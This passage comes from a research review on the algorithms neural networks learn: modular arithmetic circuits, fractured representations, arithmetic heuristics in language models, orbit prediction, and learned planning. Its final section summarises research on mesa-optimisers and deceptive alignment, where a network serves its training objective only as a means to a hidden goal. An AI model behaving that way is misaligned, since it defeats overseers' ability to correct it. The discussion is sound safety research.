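where φ and ψ are shifts that training sets for each neuron. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the layer receives only the sum of the two points on the circle, and these sums fill a disc. This is the Pizza's representation. If the shifts are unrelated, the layer keeps both points separately, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. In neither case does the layer receive the sum of the two angles, as it would under the Clock.

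Across hundreds of networks, the two shifts were nearly equal with both normal and constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network. For the frequency they analysed, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed a disc. Only MLPs that receive the two numbers side by side formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the disc as a flattened torus, because adding the coordinates of the torus's two circles produces the disc. In all the networks, the outputs for one frequency lay close to a ring by the end.

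This is good evidence that attention in the Clock network does not add the angles before the MLP, contrary to what Zhong and colleagues thought. But the difference they measured between the two networks' outputs remains, and two networks can form intermediate representations with the same shape and then use them differently.

Sager and colleagues' networks help explain that difference. They have no attention layer, but their distance irrelevance was above 0.97, which is more Clock-like than the original Clock. They receive the two numbers side by side, so they can treat each one separately. Zhong and colleagues' network with constant attention receives only the sum of the two points, which shrinks as the numbers move apart. The output pattern may therefore depend more on whether the architecture keeps the inputs separate than on whether it can multiply.

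Whether the networks agree depends on how much detail the comparison includes:

| Level of description | Agreement between networks |
|---|---|
| Answers | Complete, once a network is right on every pair |
| Type of feature | High: waves at a limited number of frequencies |
| Which frequencies | Low: they vary with the random start |
| How the two inputs combine | Partial: it varies with the architecture |

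If "algorithm" means a general strategy, almost all of these networks use the same one. If the definition includes the intermediate quantities that a network computes, there are at least two, the disc and the torus. The second definition is more useful for predicting errors, because a network that relies on the disc, unlike one that relies on the torus, has weak outputs for numbers on opposite sides of its circles.

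### Why waves have the largest margin

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses the principle in its title to derive why training prefers waves to other ways of fitting the data. A network's margin is the smallest amount, over all input pairs, by which the right answer's output exceeds the highest output for a wrong answer. Doubling all the weights would raise the margin without improving the solution, so the paper compares margins among networks with the same weight norm.

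Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, no constants and the activation function x², trained on all p² pairs. If the layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 120 for p = 31, then in every solution with the largest possible margin:

- each active neuron uses a single frequency, in both its incoming and its outgoing weights
- every frequency appears in at least one neuron, which makes 15 frequencies for p = 31

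Squaring is useful here because it multiplies the two inputs together. The square of cos α + cos β contains the term 2 cos α cos β, which equals cos(α + β) + cos(α − β). The network needs cos(α + β), and neurons with different shifts can cancel the rest.

The earlier example with p = 31 shows why more frequencies help. With all 15 frequencies, the right answer scores 15 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5, so the right answer leads by 15.5, or 1.03 per frequency. The lead per frequency is only 0.40 with the three frequencies in the table and 0.02 with a single frequency.

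To prove that no network has a larger margin, Morwani and colleagues first weighted all pairs equally and found that single-frequency neurons contribute most to the average margin. They then combined such neurons into a network that gives every pair the same margin. Its smallest margin therefore equals its average, which is the largest average possible. No network's smallest margin can exceed that value, so this network is optimal. Other solutions fit all the data without using waves, but they have smaller margins.

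An earlier theorem links the margin to training. For networks trained on cross-entropy with a penalty on the weight norm, the weights with the lowest total loss approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero. This resembles Varma and colleagues' idea of efficiency, since both compare a solution's outputs with the weights it uses.

The theorem describes the best weights but does not prove that gradient descent reaches them, although training came close in Morwani and colleagues' experiments. It also uses an unusual norm, which adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths instead of the squares, though a ReLU network trained with the ordinary squared penalty also learned wave-like weights. Finally, the theorem assumes that the training set contains every pair, so it can't explain why a network trained on only some pairs gets the others right.

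The theorem also predicts too many frequencies for most architectures. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the input numbers, reduced the frequencies it used from all of them to a handful. They say they don't know why. The theorem therefore explains why the features are waves better than it explains how many frequencies a network uses.

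### The same computation in different numbers of neurons

Sager and colleagues note that the earlier studies that mapped these circuits all used ordinary gradients and similar optimisers. To test how much the result depends on this, they varied the learning rule, meaning both the method that computes a signal for each weight and the optimiser that turns those signals into steps.

The learning rules that led to grokking included Adam, Muon, Shampoo and six other optimisers. Networks trained with deep feedback control, which replaces the gradient with corrections from a controller that steers the network's output, also grokked. The delay before networks generalised ranged from about 500 to about 13,000 passes through the data. The rules that led only to memorisation included sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Networks trained with two versions of feedback alignment,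 which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, also failed to generalise.

For every rule that grokked, the networks learned the same kind of Fourier computation, by the paper's tests. A formula made only of waves in a + b − c explained between 42% and 90% of the variation in the outputs, depending on the rule. For the two rules where Sager and colleagues checked, the formula alone still gave the right answer on every unseen pair. With ordinary Adam, the unexplained variation correlated only weakly (0.235) between runs from different random starts, so there is little sign of a second algorithm that the networks share.

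The number of neurons that took part did depend on the rule. To count them, Sager and colleagues took the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed

(Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

If 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the others have none, the effective count is 100. With Adam, the first hidden layer had an effective count of about 154 out of 256, and 84 neurons did almost nothing. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights to the same length, keeping its direction. The effective count rose to 254. The training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

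Outgoing weights alone can be misleading, because doubling a ReLU neuron's outgoing weights and halving its incoming weights leaves its effect on the output unchanged. Sager and colleagues therefore also weighted each neuron by its activity. By that measure, the effective share of the layer rose from 34% to 81%, so the computation itself had spread out. When they switched to equal credit in a network that had already grokked, the outgoing weights evened out within 300 passes and test accuracy stayed above 98%.

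The cause was the balance between gradient and weight decay. This set-up adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the total to a roughly standard step size. A neuron with a small gradient therefore still takes a full step, and most of that step shrinks its weights. Two further experiments confirmed this. Rescaling only the decay term for each neuron spread the computation as widely as equal credit did, while rescaling gradient and decay together, which keeps their balance, left it concentrated.

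Two networks that give the same answers and use the same general algorithm can still respond quite differently to damage or further training. Sager and colleagues could remove the 62% of neurons with the smallest outgoing weights from the network trained with Adam and keep its accuracy above 90%, but they could remove only 20% from the equalised network. The equalised network was more robust when they removed neurons at random. The Adam network needed 640 passes to reach 90% accuracy when retrained on subtraction, while the equalised network needed 1,540, which was no faster than training from scratch. Much of the difference came from the Adam network's nearly unused neurons, which were available for the new task.

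### Agreement beyond arithmetic

Modular addition has an unusually regular structure, and researchers disagree about what networks learn even on similar tasks. For combining permutations, one team reported that networks use a generalised form of angle addition. A later team found that networks trained under the same conditions sort the permutations into sets, as in the Chinese Remainder Theorem. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate sets of this kind for every operation that forms a mathematical group, but they have not tested the many groups between modular addition and permutations.

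For most tasks, nobody knows the candidate algorithms in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a test that doesn't require knowing them. To compare two models, the test makes variants of each by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then checks whether a model's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, both outcomes should be about equally common, which gives a score near 1. If a model is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

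Sun and Toneva first tried their test on transformers whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and a counting one, so the test also detects partial similarity.

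They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia language models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This matches earlier studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

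The result gives some reason to expect findings about a small model to apply to a larger one from the same family, but less reason to expect them to apply to another developer's model, even one that completes the same sentences correctly. But the test depends on having correctly identified which parts of a model matter for the task, and similar internal activity is indirect evidence of a shared algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't show which of these led them to different solutions.

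## Does training find one general procedure or a patchwork of partial rules?

Networks trained on modular addition mostly learn a procedure that works for every pair of numbers. A network could instead cover its inputs with many narrow rules, each correct for some of them. Both solutions can reach a low training loss and even compute the same function.

### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture.

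The first network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by networks. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made new versions by randomly changing the weights of the networks that generated those pictures and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no set target and could continue from pictures that others had published. They bred thousands of pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

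To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved one as an ordinary layered network that does the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to match the picture's 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical. (Kumar and colleagues call the method SGD, but every step used all the pixels, so there was no minibatch noise.)

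A hidden neuron also has one value per pixel, so one can draw it as a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's neurons look like a patchwork of irregular patterns, which combine into a symmetric skull only in the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected places. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. For example, let B(z) be a bump that equals 1 at z = 0 and falls to 0 once z is more than 0.4 from zero. These two formulas both draw bright spots at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5:

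B(|x| − 0.5)

B(x − 0.5) + B(x + 0.5)

The first computes the symmetry once and reuses it, so changing its 0.5 to 0.6 moves both spots outwards. The second is fractured, and changing one of its constants moves only one spot.

Weight sweeps apply the same test to real networks by varying one weight and redrawing the picture. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, make it wink, or swing the apple's stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks usually broke the symmetry and distorted the picture. When one of these sweeps changed the apple's size, it also changed the stem. Kumar and colleagues chose the sweeps printed in the paper to show both methods at their best, and they also published the full set.

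They also looked for less obvious kinds of order in the trained networks. Combinations of neurons showed slightly more structure than single neurons, but far less than in the evolved network. Sweeps along random directions in weight space gave the same contrast as sweeps of single weights. Networks trained with only ReLU neurons also had fractured representations.

### What the comparison can and can't show

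Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that SGD must produce fractured networks. They cite a 2011 experiment in which NEAT, which had also evolved the original Picbreeder pictures, had to reproduce them as fixed targets and produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. They suspect that pursuing a single fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, well before any picture resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it.

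The comparison favours Picbreeder in an important way, because its visitors unintentionally selected for the property that weight sweeps measure. They bred from random variations of existing networks, so a network whose variations looked sensible was more likely to have descendants. The training loss did not reward this property. The targets were also pictures that visitors had already bred on Picbreeder, so a tidy solution existed, but gradient descent may have had no path to it.

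Architecture may also matter. On the original evolved architecture, which has few connections, gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts and never drew the skull. It succeeded only on the layered version, which has many connections that the evolved solution doesn't need.

The study covers three pictures and relies mostly on visual judgement. Each network trained on every pixel of its picture, so there were no unseen inputs on which a fractured network could fail. The sweeps make it plausible that such a network would be harder to adapt, but Kumar and colleagues did not train the networks on anything else.

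*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) connects this idea to the loss of old skills during new training, and describes tidy representations as rare among all those that solve a problem. Rarity alone doesn't explain the result, because functions with few errors are also rare among all possible functions, yet they occupy most of the relevant volume of weight space in the digit experiments of Mingard and colleagues.

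*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points in the other direction. It extends work on belief states to worlds made of separate parts. If five independent parts each have three hidden states, a joint belief has 3⁵ = 243 entries. A network can store the same information in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions by keeping a separate belief about each part. The paper's hypothesis is that transformers do this. The saving in dimensions favors separating the parts during training, and a network drawing a single skull may have no similar saving.

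### Arithmetic in language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. In their tests, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. It might have learned one procedure for adding, or several that now cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

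In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", where each number is a single token. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different prompt to find which components affect the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the task. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough.

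Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls in some interval. The prompt "226 − 68 =" activates several such neurons, each of which raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They found that 91% of the most important neurons matched at least one type of rule they had defined.

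Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where that type's rule applied, and by less on other prompts. This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons as their rules suggest.

Finding partial rules in Llama 3 8B's neurons is weaker evidence that the model has no general procedure. In the modular-addition networks of McCracken and colleagues, each neuron also narrows the answer only to about half of the numbers, but together the neurons work for every pair because they all use waves at a few shared frequencies. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by patterns that people can recognise, so they could have missed a scheme that links the rules. However, a complete scheme should make no mistakes, and Llama 3 8B makes some within the range they tested. They also caution that models which read numbers one digit at a time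 might work differently, since the methods taught at school depend on separate digits.

### Circuits for variants of one task

Another way to look for a general procedure is to vary the wording or difficulty of a task and see whether the same circuit still explains the model's behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on the other variants of the same task. The table shows how often each circuit in a pair also worked for the other circuit's variant.

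| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |

A circuit for one variant therefore often misses part of what the model does on another. The box task shows this most clearly. In Qwen2.5, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Neighbouring positions had more similar circuits than distant ones. This looks more like a set of overlapping mechanisms than one rule for all positions.

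Addition did better, with three of the five pairs transferring both ways and none failing both ways. This suggests that the model reuses some components across these variants. That is compatible with a bag of heuristics, because Rai and colleagues treat a whole MLP layer as one component, so two prompts can share a circuit while using different neurons within it. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operator were unique to that operator, although the overall flow of information was similar.

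A circuit that explains performance well can also contain more than one mechanism, so a high score for one circuit is no evidence that the model has one procedure. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task, the standard method returned a single circuit that reproduced 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the boxes. Circuits found on either task alone hardly worked on the other.

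### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts well can apply the underlying law to something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The network saw the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its mean squared error for the next positions was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the last positions.

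Under Newton's laws, an orbit's future depends on its state, which Vafa and colleagues define as the planet's position and velocity relative to the sun and the two masses. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labelled by a different simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. A learner that organises its knowledge around the state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. The network often didn't, and it also made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

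They then trained the network to predict the gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. Its predictions were poor. They used a program that searches for formulas to fit those predictions on five samples of solar systems, and got a different law each time, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). As a control, a simple method given the true state recovered the correct law every time.

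The five formulas show that the network's errors don't fit any one stable law. The network may not contain five laws, though, because a search program returns some formula even for predictions that follow no simple rule. The result is consistent with the theorems that competent agents encode a model of their world, since this network wasn't competent at the new tasks.

Networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello almost always predict legal moves. In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained one of these networks further to output the whole board. Its boards were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones. The network seems to have kept mainly the information it needed to predict the next move.

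Pretraining still helped on a new task, evidently because even incomplete knowledge of the board was useful. A transformer that had learned to predict moves reached 95.6% accuracy at identifying which colour had more tiles, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for distant bins. After training, a linear regression on the tokens' internal vectors recovered only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Without accurate positions, the network can't compute the accurate distances it would need to calculate the force.

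Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make the predictions more stable. They found that the number of past positions available to the network determined what it represented. With 100 positions, a linear regression on the network's activity recovered 99.8% of the variation in the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse, but about 90% of the variation in the force. With two positions, the regression recovered 99.9% of the variation for the force and about 90% for the ellipse.

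The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²

A network that sees only two positions can compute the first two terms directly, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which gravity determines. A network that sees the whole path can fit an ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The ellipse method predicted better over many steps because it was less sensitive to noise.

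So a network can fail to find Newton's law without having learned a patchwork of partial rules. Fitting an ellipse is a general procedure for a planet orbiting a fixed sun, though it does not extend to other problems about forces. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the original set-up, and their regressions show what information the network contains, but not whether it would apply that information to a new task.

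### Why a patchwork can be easier to find

Each narrow rule lowers the loss as soon as it works, whereas a general procedure may be useless until all its parts are in place. A small model shows how this can decide the outcome. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of example, each with a target of 1. The network has a separate patch for each kind, whose output is the product of two weights. It also has a general procedure that works for all kinds, whose output is the product of three weights. If all the weights start at 0.01 and r is the remaining error, gradient flow gives

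patch: dw/dt = rw/n

general procedure: dw/dt = rw²

The patch is at a disadvantage because only one example in n trains it, but the general procedure has a disadvantage too, because each of its weights can't grow much until two others have grown.

| Kinds of example | Patches alone half learned at | General procedure alone half learned at | What training finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | t = 46 | t = 99 | Patches |
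| 100 | t = 461 | t = 99 | General procedure |

With ten kinds of example, the patches remove the error before the general procedure has developed much. Its weights stop at about 0.019 because no error remains to change them. The patches would contribute nothing on an eleventh kind.

The way Pythia learned arithmetic fits this account. Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter model from training steps 23,000 to 143,000. The heuristics found in the final model developed gradually. Across the checkpoints, those already present accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed at the time. No other mechanism appeared to come first or take over later. However, the model was already fairly good at arithmetic by the first checkpoint, so the study doesn't cover the earliest stage of learning.

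Training doesn't always end in a patchwork. In grokking on modular addition, a Fourier circuit eventually replaces memorised answers. This circuit can grow in pieces. Each frequency alone gives the right answer a small lead, so a partial circuit already helps. The argument from piecewise gains applies mainly to procedures that have no useful partial versions, like a parity without its intermediate steps.

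### What favours a general procedure

In the model above, going from 10 to 100 kinds of example is enough to change which solution wins. More data also unified separate pieces in experiments by Liu and colleagues. A network trained on simple waves cut into bins had to learn that its tokens lie along one line. Doubling the training data cut the unexplained part of the network's map of this line by a little more than half, while doubling the number of bins multiplied it by about 2.5. Adding data helped less when there was already a lot of it.

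More examples of the same task don't always help, though. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million solar systems, and it still didn't apply Newton's law. Its task was always to predict where the planet would be next, which a network can do without computing a force. Training on different tasks that share only the underlying law would better test whether variety helps. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar experiment, in which one network draws many different skulls, but they have not run it.

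Limited capacity should also favor a general procedure, because a small network has no room for a separate rule for every case. The evidence is clearest for limits on how much of the past a network can use. Allowing only two past positions produced the representation of force, and Vafa and colleagues found a related effect in networks trained to follow a walker on a line of five positions. They measured how consistently each network treated different histories that end at the same position, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An LSTM, which has to carry information forward in a fixed-size state, scored 0.78, and a transformer scored 0.48. On Othello, however, the LSTM scored 0.56 and the transformer 0.70, so restricting memory doesn't always help. The experiments on sparse parity showed that having fewer neurons can also make a procedure harder to find.

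Weight decay favours the solution that needs less total weight. With ten kinds of example, the patches in the small model need 20 weights of about 1, and the general procedure needs only three. But decay also shrinks procedures that are only partly learned. If it removes a fraction λ of each weight per unit of time, the patches settle where r/n = λ. The general procedure then grows only if rw is greater than λ, which requires w to be above 1/n, or 0.1 for ten kinds. Here w is only 0.019, so weight decay would erase the general procedure even though it is the better solution.

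This may help explain why weight decay works only in some cases. It appears to drive grokking on modular addition, where the general circuit can become strong enough to compete. Vafa and colleagues used weight decay in all their training runs, but their networks still didn't organise new tasks around the true state. Kumar and colleagues suggest that carefully chosen regularisation might make representations less fractured, but they didn't test this. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes a more direct pressure, adding a term to the loss that rewards regular patterns of neuron activity like those in the Picbreeder networks.

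## Will training produce internal search or hidden objectives?

A network could learn to search, a general procedure in which it generates possible actions, predicts their results and chooses the action that best serves some objective. In an unfamiliar situation, a network that relies on a collection of narrow rules will often just perform badly, but one that searches could stay competent while pursuing an objective that its designers never intended. AI safety researchers therefore want to know whether training produces such networks.

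### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through weights for a low loss. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser. The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

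The network's own objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where only the doors are red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red objects will earn the same reward. If the doors later turn blue and other objects are red, the agent that seeks red objects will navigate skilfully to the wrong places. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the network's objective match the training objective. In the extreme case of a mismatch, called deceptive alignment, a network serves the training objective only as a means to some other end.

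They use a simple model to explain why training might favour search. There are N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It spends f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation, and divides the rest among rules for single situations. Each situation then receives

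(P − f(x))/N + x

With invented values of P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², the best division is:

| Situations N | Bits from rules, per situation | Bits from search, per situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 45 | 10 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 30 |

Variety therefore favours search, much as it favoured the general procedure over the patches in the previous section. But this conclusion depends on the model's assumption that training finds the best division. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs a path along which performance mostly improves, and that a search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place. Gradient descent faces the same obstacle when learning a parity without its intermediate steps.

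### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a network with a separate search program. The study examined the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass and reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each square as a token, so researchers can look for information about a future move on the squares involved.

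The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Typically the player gives up a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's next move (the third in the sequence) is decisive. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which a different move was best. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activity on one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board.

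In layer 10, replacing the activity on the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect of 0.55. One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination to the first's. Deleting that single connection, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier could predict the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

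This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but search also involves comparing alternatives, and Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined puzzles with two promising lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found information about the fifth move and faint traces of the seventh. However, the mechanism varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered mainly when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to. The network may therefore use several specialised forms of look-ahead.

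Correct look-ahead doesn't guarantee a correct move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the same network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the solution but the final output did not. The network showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too. Most of the solutions required a sacrifice, while the later layers shifted towards safer play. When they changed the network's activity to counteract this shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

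The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these failures, that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network therefore doesn't simply pick the move with the highest estimate, as a straightforward mesa-optimiser would.

The training data also limit what we can learn from Leela about search arising without help. Nobody supervised the network's internal steps, but it was trained to imitate the results of tree searches guided by an earlier version.

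### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban provides a test without such targets. In this puzzle game, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned from rewards over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of what its actions do. Its recurrent network runs the same computation three times before each move, and its memory has a separate location for each square of the 8 × 8 board.

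Linear classifiers applied to this memory could predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predicted directions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the routes became more accurate during the extra computation. In the examples they examined, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and longer routes replaced ones that turned out to be blocked.

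To test whether these routes control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They edited its memory to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one, then counted how often it solved the level by taking the long route. The ranges cover edits to each of the network's three layers.

| Route edited | Edits based on the classifiers | Random edits of similar size |
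|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The routes also became readable at about the same point in training that the agent began to benefit from extra computation. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how the weights of a similar network build such routes. Some weights extend a route by one step, in either direction. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it.

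This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a form of search from rewards alone. The architecture probably helps a lot, because repeated local updates on a grid are well suited to extending routes. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that memory would make learned search more likely. Partial versions of the search may also be useful, since a route of two or three squares is enough when a box is close to its target. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. The experiments are not evidence of a hidden objective, since the routes lead to the targets that the game rewards.

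### Planning ahead in language models

A language model produces one token at a time but may also compute something about later words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of activity associated with those words) were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers could change the ending by suppressing these features and adding one for another word, but only at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the new line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems.

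Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also shape the words that lead up to it. Predicting the word from the model's activity with a probe isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning.

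Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word should be "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was right. Switching off features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them often corrected models that had failed. Larger models also rhymed couplets more than half the time, but they found little sign that the rhyme word shaped the rest of the line.

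Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the line-break experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Interventions worked only next to the rhyme word. The method for finding features differed from the one in the original experiment, so it could have missed a plan. A further test avoided features by replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

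These results are compatible if planning over a whole line appears only in larger or differently trained models. Jacopin's models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is an older model. A model can also choose a rhyme in advance without comparing several plans by how well they serve an objective.

### Learning to search a graph

Artificial tasks let researchers control the training data and check the answers exactly. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a start point, a goal point and a list of one-way links between points. The transformers had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

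Whether a network learned to search a graph depended on its training examples. In graphs with randomly placed links, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did badly when it had to look further ahead. Saparov and colleagues then generated examples that covered all distances equally and gave no advantage to shortcuts. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 points each, became almost perfect.

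Researchers traced which attention operations affected the answers and found an algorithm that merges paths. For each point in the graph, the network stores a set of points reachable from it, and each layer can combine two such sets. If one layer records that 5 is reachable from 3 and 3 from 1, the next can record that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so four layers can cover eight steps. The trained networks didn't always merge the largest available sets, because they had more layers than their training graphs required. One network trained on distances of up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but not longer distances.

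Among eight-layer networks trained from 14 random starts for each graph size, the share that learned the training task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. For graphs of up to 31 points, bigger networks didn't consistently need less training.

Letting the network write out a search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled on larger graphs. Step-by-step supervision had helped much more with parity, possibly because each step of a running parity depends on two bits, whereas each step of this search requires comparing the list of links with the list of points already visited.

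Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training won't give future transformers a robust ability to search. They acknowledge that much larger models or training with a curriculum might succeed, and their conclusion goes well beyond what experiments on small networks can show.

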